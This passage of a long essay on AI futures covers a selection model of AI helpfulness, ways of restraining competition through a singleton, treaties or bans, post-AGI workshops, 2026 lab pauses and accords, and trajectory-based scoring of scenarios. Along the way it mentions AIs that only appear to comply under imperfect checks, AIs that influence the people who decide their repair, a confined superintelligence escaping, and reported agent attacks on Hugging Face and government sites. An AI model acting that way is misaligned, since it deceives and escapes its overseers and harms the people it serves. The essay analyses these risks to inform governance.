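### When helpful behaviour isn't enough

Selection favours the amount of help that is best for an AI lineage, which may be less than humans need. To compare the two amounts, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows in each human generation at the rate

γ + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, and ν is the number of AI instances per human. Λ(ν) measures how much AIs affect people, and it rises as AIs become more numerous. β₊ is the benefit of helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm of unhelpful activity. The behaviour of AIs hardly matters when they are rare, but when they are very common, the human population can keep growing only if f is above a threshold. If Λ(ν) can increase without limit, this threshold is β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

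If the required share is 0.32, an illustrative value, self-repair must stay below 0.082 times human repair, assuming the same shocks and costs as before and perfect human accuracy. The last formula gives a required share of 0.32 when helpful activity does slightly more than twice as much good as unhelpful activity does harm.

| Self-repair compared with human repair | Selected share of helpful behaviour | Human population in the long run |
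|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.351 | Grows |
| 0.20 | 0.204 | Dies out |
| 0.45 | 0 | Dies out |

The last column assumes that AIs can outgrow humans even without human repairs. In the middle row, about a fifth of AI activity still helps people even as humanity disappears, so seeing helpful AIs everywhere would not show that the future was safe.

The outcome is different if AIs can't repair themselves and the supply of repairs shrinks with the human population. As humans decline, fewer AIs recover from each shock, until there are too few AIs to do much harm and the human population recovers. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AIs then began to multiply again. In the model, AIs' complete dependence on humans for repairs can prevent human extinction even when AIs don't help enough, but the human population may decline repeatedly.

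### The same start with different shocks

A larger human population may be able to repair more AIs, which makes helping people more valuable to the AIs, and more help allows the population to grow. This feedback can also run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated the feedback with a 10% chance of a shock per AI generation, a 20% cost of helping and 98% human accuracy. The required share was again 0.32.

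At the start, the selected share is too low, but the human population still grows because AIs are rare. For the selected share to pass 0.32, humans must become numerous enough to repair AIs nearly six times as well as the AIs can repair themselves. If AIs multiply too fast, the human population starts shrinking before this happens.

Two of the runs had identical parameters and starting populations. In one, five shocks during the first human generation slowed the AIs down. The selected share passed 0.32 in the fourth human generation, and the human population then grew without limit. The other run had only one shock in the first generation. AIs became common too soon, the human population declined, and its falling capacity for repair reduced the selected share to zero.

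Humans won the race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs with different random shocks. The other 48% may include races that were still undecided after ten generations, as well as human extinctions. Lo and Zhao illustrated each outcome with the first run that produced it, so five shocks are not a threshold for success.

This is strong path dependence, because the model includes no way to return once the selected share has passed 0.32. In the model, the early shocks are bad for the AIs and good for people. In reality, a failure that disabled most AIs could also cut off food, medicine and electricity for people who relied on those AIs. The growth equation leaves out this harm, so the runs aren't evidence that people should welcome failures.

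### How the incentive to help can disappear

AIs could invest in their ability to repair themselves. Lo and Zhao find that selection then switches abruptly from one kind of insurance, human repair, to the other, self-repair. In the example with a 5% cost of helping and perfect accuracy, a lineage spends 2% of its resources on helping people. As soon as spending 5% on self-repair would restore as many copies as human repair does, selection favours lineages that spend the 2% on self-repair and don't help at all. A modest improvement in technology could therefore reduce the selected share from 0.40 to zero.

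Helping can also disappear without new technology if people have a fixed capacity for repair and must divide it among more and more AIs. Suppose self-repair starts at 0.05 times human repair, which gives a selected share of 0.351. If the AI population doubles, human repair per instance halves and the share falls to 0.302, which is below 0.32. If the population grows a little more than eightfold, the share falls to zero.

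Whether this dilution is permanent depends on whether AIs can keep growing in number without human repairs. This requires little self-repair. For example, a lineage that grows by half in each normal generation and suffers a shock in one generation out of twenty can keep growing if about one instance in 2,200 survives each shock unaided. Dilution is a weaker threat if repairs don't have to be divided, as when one software patch fixes every copy.

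The incentive also depends on people continuing to distinguish helpful AIs from unhelpful ones, which takes effort. People who never check which AIs they repair may benefit from the helpful ones as much as people who do. If so, the people who check spend extra effort for no extra benefit, and selection among humans removes them. The AIs then have no incentive to help anyone.

Careful behaviour can spread if careful people keep some of its benefits for themselves, but only once enough people already practise it. In the worked example without self-repair, suppose careful people are always right and the rest repair AIs at random. More than 55% of people must then be careful before selection favours any help. Below that level, careful people take on a burden without making selection favour help. About 86% must be careful for the share to reach 0.32.

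Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait, but companies and governments will probably do most of the checking. They can change their policies within a year, and governments can fund checks through taxes. The result is therefore better understood as a warning about free riding than as a prediction about human evolution.

People currently have more direct control because they can decide which AIs to deploy. While this control lasts, they can penalise unhelpful AIs, although penalties based on imperfect checks can favour AIs that only appear to comply. If control later ends, selection favours whichever AIs leave the most copies under the new conditions. The population then moves towards the share f*, no matter how helpful it was before, as long as a lineage with that share still exists.

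This erosion can be fast. Suppose people repair AIs at random once control ends, helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation, shocks are rare, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Over that human generation, a lineage that always helps falls to 0.95^50, or about 8%, of its initial size relative to a lineage that never helps.

Selection can also be slow enough to mislead people. In three simulated cases where people continued to favour helpful AIs after control ended, the average share stayed at 0.87 or above during the first human generation, but the long-run shares were only 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years, to get close to those levels. In the case heading for 0.20, well below the one-third that humans were assumed to need, people who checked after 25 years would still have found very helpful AIs.

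### What the results depend on

The weakest part of the model is the equation for human growth. Lo and Zhao assume it rather than derive it from how people earn a living, share resources or decide to have children. They also assume that humans would keep multiplying without AI and that every unhelpful AI does some harm, even one that leaves people alone. The formula for f* doesn't use this equation and could still be right if the equation is wrong, but the required share and the race between humans and AIs depend on it entirely.

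The equation also measures the number of people rather than their wellbeing or control. A population could grow even if its members were miserable or powerless. The model can therefore show that one future supports more people than another, but it can't place either on a map of control and wellbeing.

The result also depends on instances in a lineage choosing independently whether to help. If they all act together in each generation, the lineage can't reduce its risk by having some instances help while others don't. In the worked example, selection would then favour always helping if self-repair were below about 0.088 times human repair, and never helping above that. Coordination would therefore lower the level of self-repair at which helping disappears, but increase the amount of help below that level.

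The race simulations also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to the share that selection favours. The slow erosion after control ends shows that this can be a poor approximation. More capable AIs might anticipate selection and change their behaviour before it acts, or influence the people who decide which systems to repair.

Nobody has good estimates of the main parameters, and Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are not quantitative forecasts. They tried 400,000 random combinations of parameter values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair and no rewards. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. Adding a 20% reward for the AIs that people choose to support raised this to 36.4%. These figures are not probabilities that humans will survive, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Within this model, though, occasional repairs seem to be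 a much weaker incentive than regular rewards.

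## Restraining competition and what it costs

Rewarding helpful AIs is meant to steer competition while letting it continue. A more direct remedy is to limit competition itself, so that companies, states and AIs no longer gain by giving up what they value. People could put a single authority over everyone, make binding agreements among several powers, or ban only the most dangerous activities. These remedies overlap, because a ban needs someone to enforce it, but they differ in how much monitoring they require, how long they must keep working and what happens if they fail.

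### A single authority

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists two powers a singleton would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it could control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

A world government is one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine could be another, and might stay so far in the background that people hardly noticed it. A moral code could also become one if it required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had adopted the code, the rest would do better by joining them, and it could end up governing the whole world with nobody in charge.

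All singletons can solve worldwide coordination problems. They could end arms races and the race to burn galaxies for speed, and change which traits evolution favours. In Lo and Zhao's model, for example, a singleton could ensure that helpful AIs always left more copies than unhelpful ones.

To keep restraining competition, a singleton has to detect anyone who might become strong enough to defy it, for as long as a challenger could arise, which may be for ever. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind-control technology might make that possible. The singleton's power also has to extend to every rival, so a world government isn't a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens are close enough to threaten it. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that had held itself back would lose to fully developed power-maximising aliens, or get caught in an arms race with them, but he suspects life is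 so rare that no aliens are within reach.

If a singleton turns bad, so does the whole civilisation. Suppose any government has a 1% chance per year of becoming a tyranny. Under a world government, everyone would then have an even chance of living in a tyranny within 69 years. If tyranny were permanent, about half of 100 independent states would also be tyrannies by then, so the average person would be no better off. Having many states helps because the free ones can help end tyranny elsewhere, by force, by taking in people who leave or by example. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it for this reason. It would have to let them compete enough to learn from each other, but not so much that harmful competition returned.

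A country that tried to build a singleton by force might start the war that the singleton was meant to prevent. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually, citing the long trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations. If he is right, people may have more influence over what kind of singleton forms than over whether one does.

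### Agreements among several powers

An agreement leaves several powers in place, so people in a badly run country still have somewhere else to go and other countries to compare it with. But each power needs to know that the others are complying. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on this assurance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit AI training, track chips and ban some research until developers could build superintelligence safely. By the paper's own account, countries would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. The agreement would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, though the paper argues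 that the present race creates more.

A second proposal appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but not prevent it. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. This should be practical because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the checking equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

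The plan also tries to discourage either side from leaving. If the deal broke down, the United States and China would both lose the computing power they had built under it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres. Alternatively, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Neither side could then use the agreement as a pause to build up computing power before racing ahead.

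In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a common danger doesn't settle which country ends up stronger. The AI 2040 plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that protected the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

Suppose the United States will sign a treaty only if it stays at least nine months ahead, and China only if the gap shrinks to six months or less. No treaty satisfies both, however good the inspectors are. If fear of a shared danger led each government to relax its demand by two months, both would accept a gap of seven or eight months. Shared danger can therefore make a treaty possible, but only if both governments fear it more than they fear falling behind.

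Agreements also become more fragile with each member whose departure would end them. If every member has a 1% chance per year of leaving, a pact between two has an even chance of lasting about 34 years, and a pact among ten about seven.

A delay is much easier to enforce than a permanent ban. If people make ten serious attempts a year to build a forbidden AI and inspectors stop 99.99% of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% over ten years but 63% over a thousand. AGIs might enforce a treaty more reliably than human inspectors, if both sides trusted them. But competition resumes when a temporary agreement ends, so a delay to 2040 solves the long-run problem only if people use the time to find something more durable.

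### Bans on particular activities

A treaty offers nothing to power-maximisers, who want the race for its own sake. Carlsmith suggests stopping anyone from creating such agents, or keeping them too weak to matter. He also mentions enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and weapons build-up. People might want some of these controls anyway, to stop someone from making an AI that wants suffering or a weapon that could destroy everything.

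A ban on one kind of agent sounds far less oppressive than a world state. Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except that of power-maximisers. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier, if the rivals with an advantage did fall into such a narrow range of values.

A ban on power-maximising AIs would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can read an AI's values. Such an AI could also emerge without anyone setting out to build it. Suppose a hospital group uses AIs to raise money, and its managers copy the ones that raise the most. The AIs that care slightly more about money and slightly less about patients may be copied more each time, until money is all they care about. Carlsmith describes a gradient of this kind, and it has no obvious point at which a ban should begin.

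A spacecraft is easier to see, but a launch may be impossible to undo. If someone launches a probe at 90% of the speed of light and a police ship follows a year later at 99%, it catches up 11 years after the launch, almost ten light-years away. If the speeds are 99% and 99.9%, it catches up after 111 years. A probe travelling at the highest speed anyone can reach can never be caught. A ban on settlement therefore has to stop every launch for as long as anyone could build such a probe. If territory in space is easy to defend, it would also be impossible to rescue the inhabitants of a cruel colony later.

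One ban also tends to lead to others. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has described what a stable world that preserved humans would need. Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) summarises his list, which treats Earth as a "slow zone" and includes restrictions on having children and bans on self-improving AI, on startups and on using AI to optimise culture.

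Each item presumably blocks a way for competition to return. A startup willing to hand more decisions to AI could outgrow older companies, and a group that had more children could outgrow its neighbours. Rules that began with a few dangerous machines would end up covering families, businesses and art. A slow Earth would also need protection from anything faster that developed elsewhere, which again requires an authority whose power extends far beyond Earth.

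### Too little control or too much

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximisers, and that this restraint is itself frightening. Too little control may let competition gradually eliminate everything that doesn't help anyone win, but too much may lead to tyranny, or to stagnation because better methods are shut out. He compares stopping dangerous successors before they mature to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

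People who support restraint also can't be sure of getting the kind they want. Suppose a well-restrained world is worth 100 and a world of unrestrained competition is worth 20. If a failed attempt at restraint leads to a stagnant world worth 0, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 20%. If failure leads to a cruel tyranny worth −100, the chance has to be above 60%. Two people could agree about how bad competition is and still disagree about restraint because one of them expects a worse outcome if it fails.

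This fits a pattern that *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds among hopeful accounts of the future. People who worry most about extreme misuse of AI tolerate more concentrated power, while those who worry most about lock-in would rather spread power out and accept some chaos.

Restraint might also fail from within, because the departments of a world government would compete for budgets, and the officials who cared most about enlarging their own department might win most of the promotions. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels at once, and it's unclear what ending all of it would mean. Societies learn by trying things and keeping what works, so a society that ended all selection would probably stop learning.

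Another audience member said Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies have done with capitalism, which is to constrain some competition and leave the rest alone. Carlsmith more or less agreed, and said the true answer is sometimes boring. The precedent is encouraging, but it comes from a time when companies and governments still needed people.

### Whose control would the map record?

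A world that restrains competition successfully could land almost anywhere on the control axis, depending on who does the restraining and what "control" means.

| How the world restrains competition | Do humans rather than machines decide? | Could people together change course? |
|---|---|---|
| An elected world government | Yes | Yes, even by ending the restraint |
| A world dictator | Yes | No |
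| A treaty between two governments | Yes | Only if citizens control both governments |
| A machine that enforces a few bans | Mostly | Yes, except on the bans |
| A machine that settles every important question | No | No |

The machine that enforces a few bans is a Gatekeeper that prevents more things. Each added ban takes some control away from people, and a list of bans as long as Duvenaud's would take away a lot.

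*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a right to leave a society means little unless some authority can overrule anyone who tries to trap people. Letting people leave a society they dislike therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can leave the reach of that authority. Classical liberalism gives this role to the state. After AGI, the authority might have to overrule beings far more capable than any person, so it would probably have to be very powerful itself.

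The choice between human control and permanence is sharpest for the ban itself. If voters can lift the ban, it will eventually end unless the chance that they lift it keeps falling. Making the ban impossible to lift would prevent this, but people could then no longer decide whether to keep it.

As a compromise, a society could require two votes, a generation apart, to repeal the ban. If a passing mood has a 10% chance of producing a majority for repeal at each vote, and the moods are independent, both votes would succeed only 1% of the time. This protects the ban from momentary panic or greed but not from a lasting change of mind, which a self-governing society arguably ought to follow anyway. It is harder to decide whether society should follow a lasting change of mind that AI produced by reshaping the culture between the votes.

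### The search for stable good outcomes

Since July 2025, a series of workshops has looked for arrangements that would stay good for people after AGI. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced the first, held in the hope of learning which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable.

Several speakers at that meeting offered partial answers. Richard Ngo proposed healthy relationships between very unequal beings, modelled on those between parents and children. Jacob Steinhardt suggested publishing many examples of AIs behaving well so later models would learn from them. Aviv Ovadya discussed giving people AI delegates and building new tools for large-scale coordination. Beatrice Erkers described one future that limits agentic AGI by agreement and another that relies on decentralised technology.

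These ideas mostly concern how AIs and people might treat each other, and most leave open what would stop a less caring competitor from gaining an advantage. The comparison with parents has another weakness, because children grow up to be their parents' equals, while humans might fall further behind AIs every year.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes Duvenaud, one of the organisers, as saying that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He thought the best plan was still basically to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held.

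The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, asked participants to assume that people could control or align advanced AI, and to work out what came next. The draft programme included Ivan Vendrov on "supercooperation" as an alternative to superintelligence and Anna Yelizarova on what a universal basic income would involve.

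An organiser reported afterwards that one lesson was how enormously expensive a proper global basic income would be. A reader objected that 1% of AI companies might be enough to support everyone once AI had made the world rich. The organiser agreed that growth could eventually make the income affordable, but worried that setting it up before then would be a huge mess, and that after then the people who needed it might have little leverage. The organiser also reported that nobody yet had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans, though participants were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question.

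The organisers planned the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, one question for discussion was whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values". The planned talks included Paul Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future", David Krueger on the mechanics of pausing AGI, and Seb Krier on Coasian bargaining, in which people settle conflicts by paying each other to change what they do. There seems to be no published summary of the meeting's conclusions.

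Large-scale bargaining through AI agents is one of the more developed ideas. Agents could make it much easier to find partners, negotiate and check compliance, so people could make many deals that are now too much trouble. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* identifies two gaps in this idea. First, bargaining can produce efficient outcomes without producing fair ones, because it starts from whatever each side already owns. Second, people may compete for position one last time before AI makes everyone rich, and the winners could fix the terms of every later deal. The post finds that positive visions tend to describe the end state and leave out this dangerous period before it.

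A month after the planned date of the Berkeley meeting, Duvenaud still put the chance of doom at around 80%, according to Cognitive Revolution. He wrote in an online comment that he had spent two years asking people at the leading AI companies for details of a positive future after AGI, and had heard almost nothing beyond solving alignment while avoiding an arms race.

He is judging the plans he has heard, and few people have the job of making plans. One participant in the December meeting thought this was the main reason detailed discussion was lacking. The absence of a plan is therefore weak evidence that a stable good outcome is impossible, but much stronger evidence that nobody would be ready if AGI arrived in the next few years.

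### Restraint among rivals in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a small example of the problem. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument about competition predicts this. Anthropic may still have cared about safety, just as a fish farmer who wants clean water may switch off his filter once he expects the others to do the same.

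OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training later in the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, which the company announced in August after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

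OpenAI has paused despite having rivals, so competition doesn't rule out every pause. But its pauses followed alarming incidents involving its own systems, which gave it reasons to stop whatever its rivals did. A gradual loss of human control might never produce such an incident.

In the same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. This was probably the easiest of the three steps, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing down. The other two can't work unless rivals join.

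On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Auditors could help detect a company that broke its own rules, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could leave without legal penalty. The terms deal with how each company supervises itself, not how fast it develops AI, and they don't bind developers in China.

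A few months of good conduct would be very weak evidence that such an arrangement can last. An accord with a 60% chance of collapsing every month would still have a 6% chance of surviving its first three months. Being 95% confident that an arrangement's chance of failing was below 1% per century would require about 300 centuries without a failure, assuming the risk stayed the same as AI improved. A more informative test would be whether a company or country kept to a limit while a rival was overtaking it.

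## Judging a future by where it leads

A treaty that delayed superintelligence until 2040 would make a poor end state, because the governments that signed it would expect it to end. It could still put the world in one of the best positions for the 2030s, if people used the time to prepare. Several writers have proposed judging a state of the world partly by what is likely to follow it.

In a 2013 argument about sustainability, Bostrom suggested judging a future by where it leads. People usually call a practice sustainable if it could continue indefinitely. Bostrom proposed aiming for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state, and judging actions by whether they reduce existential risk. Mining metal for batteries at an ever faster rate can't continue forever, but it passes Bostrom's test if it leads to a safer world.

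A map based on this idea would show, for each position, the chance of a later catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. The idea is easy to abuse, since a government could defend almost any dangerous project as a temporary stage.

The chance of catastrophe also doesn't measure how good the other futures are. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating every future as either a catastrophe or close to the best possible. For example, different groups might divide the future's resources, and some might use their share much better than others. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives a calculation in which raising the value of a future where we survive from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible does as much good as removing every risk to survival. These figures imply an 80% chance of survival, because an 80% chance of a future worth 12.5% has the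 same expected value as a certain future worth 10%.

### Curves over the whole future

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, plot attributes of civilisation against time, for as long as civilisation could exist. They sort the possible curves into four classes:

- **Status quo:** civilisation stays broadly as it is.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it serious harm.
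- **Technological transformation:** a breakthrough such as advanced AI puts it on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical:** it spreads beyond Earth.

Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the present pace of technological and social change makes a major transformation likely much sooner.

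The vertical axis is unlabelled on most of the charts, because the choice of what to measure depends partly on ethics. Some ethical theories value total wellbeing, while others value the average or the position of the worst off. Extinction counts as zero, but the curve can go lower if people's lives become so bad that they would rather be unconscious.

After a catastrophe, the curve can branch. Survivors might lose industry but keep farming, or lose both. They might then die out, stay as they are or rebuild. The odds of rebuilding may change over time. Warm periods between ice ages come about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000, and farming may need one with an unusually steady climate. If so, survivors who lost farming might have to wait for the next suitable period. A Markov chain with fixed probabilities can't represent these changing odds.

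Industry may be harder to recover, because it has developed independently only once and the most accessible fossil fuels are gone, though survivors could mine ruined cities for metal. Baum and colleagues tentatively judge recovery and permanent loss similarly likely. Tegmark's Reversion scenario, a return to pre-technological life, would have the same position on a map whether or not its people could rebuild.

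The long-run loss from postponing superintelligence could be small or permanent, depending on what eventually stops civilisation's growth. If civilisation keeps doubling in size until it reaches a fixed limit, a delayed civilisation eventually reaches the same size. But if it can grow only until a fixed date, a delay of one doubling time leaves it half the size it would have been from then on.

These curves need a separate measure of human control. Baum and colleagues count any civilisation that descends from today's population, including one led by machines that people built, so a curve of the civilisation's size could keep rising after humans had lost all influence.

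### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill bases his proposal on how little anyone knows about the ideal society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate stage in which society is already on track for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody can yet describe that future. MacAskill compares viatopia to higher ground, which lost travellers can sensibly head for before they know their destination.

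He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopianism chooses an ideal society and aims for it, but past utopias often look horrible to later generations. Protopianism solves the most urgent problems one by one, which may not work if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. For instance, protopianism wouldn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to allow more time for coordination.

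To recognise a viatopia without knowing the destination, MacAskill adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

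A map of viatopias would record these resources and the chance that they lead to a very good future. It might rate a fairly poor world that could still correct its mistakes above a comfortable one that couldn't.

MacAskill's descriptions of viatopia vary in a way that affects its place on the control axis. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* describes it as a state in which society can guide itself towards a very good future, whereas the 2026 definition requires society to be on track for one. A society that can reach such a future might choose not to, and a society might be on track only because a benevolent AI is steering it. MacAskill's emphasis on reflection and collective decisions suggests that he wants society to do the steering, but the newer definition alone doesn't require this.

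He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, but that stability could conflict with keeping options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed this for every law, with a limit of 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and their being temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent terms started five years later, and those terms took effect four years after that.

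A commenter on Forethought's plan for extending short periods of reflection points out that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could also gradually lead to lock-in. An expiry date protects people only if they can still refuse to renew the constitution when it expires.

### How the ranking can reverse

Judging states by their futures can completely reverse their ranking. The three states below have invented values per century, and a fall to zero is permanent. A state with a constant hazard rate of q per century lasts 1/q centuries on average, so its expected total value is its value per century divided by q.

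| State | Value per century | What can happen | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10% chance per century of falling to zero | 10/0.10 = 100 |
| Y | 4 | 1% chance per century of falling to zero | 4/0.01 = 400 |
| Z | 2 for five centuries | Then a 60% chance of a state worth 10 with a 1% hazard, and otherwise zero | 5 × 2 + 0.6 × 10/0.01 = 610 |

The order is X, Y, Z if they are ranked by conditions today, and the reverse if they are ranked by expected total. Z is the least pleasant to live in for five centuries but has the best prospects, much like a hard but successful period of preparation.

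These totals give a life ten thousand years from now the same weight as one today. Baum and colleagues point out that some ethical theories do this, while others discount later benefits or count only effects on people who already exist. The next table shows the totals when each century counts for less than the one before.

| Weight of each century relative to the previous one | X | Y | Z | Order |
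|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 400 | 610 | Z, Y, X |
| 99% | 92 | 201 | 297 | Z, Y, X |
| 95% | 69 | 67 | 87 | Z, X, Y |
| 90% | 53 | 37 | 41 | X, Z, Y |
| 80% | 36 | 19 | 16 | X, Y, Z |

A discount of only 0.15% a year restores the snapshot order. At 1% a year, Z's total is about 3, and the good state it might lead to contributes only 0.07 of that. The hazards already include the chance that the future never arrives, so discounting for that reason, as some people do, would count the risk twice.

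Small changes in the hazards matter just as much. X would have a higher total than Y if X's hazard were below 2.5%, and a higher total than Z if it were below about 1.6%. If Z also had a 10% hazard in each of its first five centuries, its total would fall to about 362, below Y's. If the good state after Z had a hazard of 5% instead of 1%, Z's total would be 130.

What follows a state can matter more than how long the state lasts. If X ended by turning into Y instead of falling to zero, its total would be 100 + 400 = 500, which is more than Y's 400 despite X's high hazard. If X instead turned into a miserable world worth −5 per century, with a 1% chance of ending each century, its total would be 100 − 500 = −400.

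Expected totals have problems too. Z has a 40% chance of delivering a total of only 10, the amount X provides in its first century, and a cautious person might refuse that gamble. Uncertainty about hazards also has a large effect. If Y's hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average hazard is about 5%, which would give a total of 79. But the expected total is the average of 4,000 and 40, or 2,020, so it depends mostly on how safe the state might turn out to be. If there is any chance that the hazard is zero, the expected total is infinite, unless something else sets an end date, as the Sun does for a civilisation that never leaves Earth.

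### Three scenarios redrawn

The table below adds the missing information for three of Tegmark's scenarios. The entries are judgements based on his descriptions and the earlier arguments about competition, and they don't include probabilities.

| | Egalitarian Utopia | Enslaved God with good controllers | Benevolent Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | High control, high wellbeing | High control, high wellbeing | Low control, high wellbeing |
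| Route of entry | People abolish property and guarantee incomes, and nobody builds a superintelligence | A team builds a superintelligence and confines it | A team gives a superintelligence the goal of human flourishing and hands over control |
| Duration | Until someone builds a superintelligence | Perhaps years or decades, if it resembles most organisations | As long as the AI keeps its goal and its power |
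| Outside pressure | Groups that rely more on AI can outgrow the rest | Rivals may have AIs of their own | Little on Earth, because the AI bans rivals |
| Likely drift | Towards less control | Towards lower wellbeing, as power corrupts | Towards lower wellbeing, as life loses its purpose |
| Exits people could reverse | Private property returns | Bad controllers take over, but others can still remove them | None, unless the AI agrees |
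| Exits people probably couldn't reverse | People build a Gatekeeper, or an uncontrolled superintelligence takes over | The AI escapes, or its controllers hand it power | The AI's goal changes |

Egalitarian Utopia and Enslaved God are close together on the static map, but they face different pressures. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* distinguishes competitive erosion, where rivalry gradually removes whatever doesn't help anyone compete, from capture, where a narrow group seizes the power to steer society. Erosion is probably the greater danger to Egalitarian Utopia. Capture would be easier in Enslaved God, because a few people already hold the power to steer society.

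An Enslaved God can also become a Benevolent Dictator, as in the Omega story. Someone who prefers the Enslaved God scenario because humans stay in charge should therefore consider how likely the AI's controllers are to give up control.

Egalitarian Utopia can end irreversibly in either a good or a bad future. Suppose that in each century people have a 20% chance of building a Gatekeeper and a 5% chance of losing control to a superintelligence. The utopia then lasts four centuries on average and ends with a Gatekeeper 80% of the time. Halving both chances would double its expected duration but wouldn't change the odds of each ending. To improve those odds, people would have to make losing control less likely relative to building a Gatekeeper.

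### Futures with dates

Some scenario sets already show how one condition leads to another. *Singularity Possibilities Map* has readers answer about 20 questions on AI capability, alignment, governance and power, then shows which of 28 outcomes their answers imply, with a timeline. The answers record a route to that outcome, but they reflect the reader's beliefs and don't show how likely the route is.

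Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios running to about 2029, each with two endings and a list of assumptions. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor or many control it. The two endings of the Plateau scenario share a history until a leading company bets on a giant training run in 2027. If the run fails, investment collapses, but people keep using cheap and helpful AI tools. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, researchers later remove its safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks. Publishing the model is clearly irreversible, because nobody can recall it once copies are online.

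Dates let readers check a scenario against events, which they can't do with an undated dot on a map. In Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026, so evidence of rapid improvement at that time would count against it.

The scenarios would still serve their main purpose if a date were wrong. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present them in *Advanced AI* as an aid to decisions under deep uncertainty, and policymakers can use them to look for plans that work in several futures. Each scenario has two endings, which aren't necessarily equally likely. But a scenario that stops in 2029 can't show whether its ending lasts, even when its last line describes society settling into a new balance.

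### What a static map is good for

A static map helps people say what they want. Someone can prefer Egalitarian Utopia to Benevolent Dictator without knowing how either would arise. If the map ranked scenarios by expected total, two people who chose differently might not know whether they disagreed about what makes life good or about which world would last. Asking about values first separates the two disagreements.

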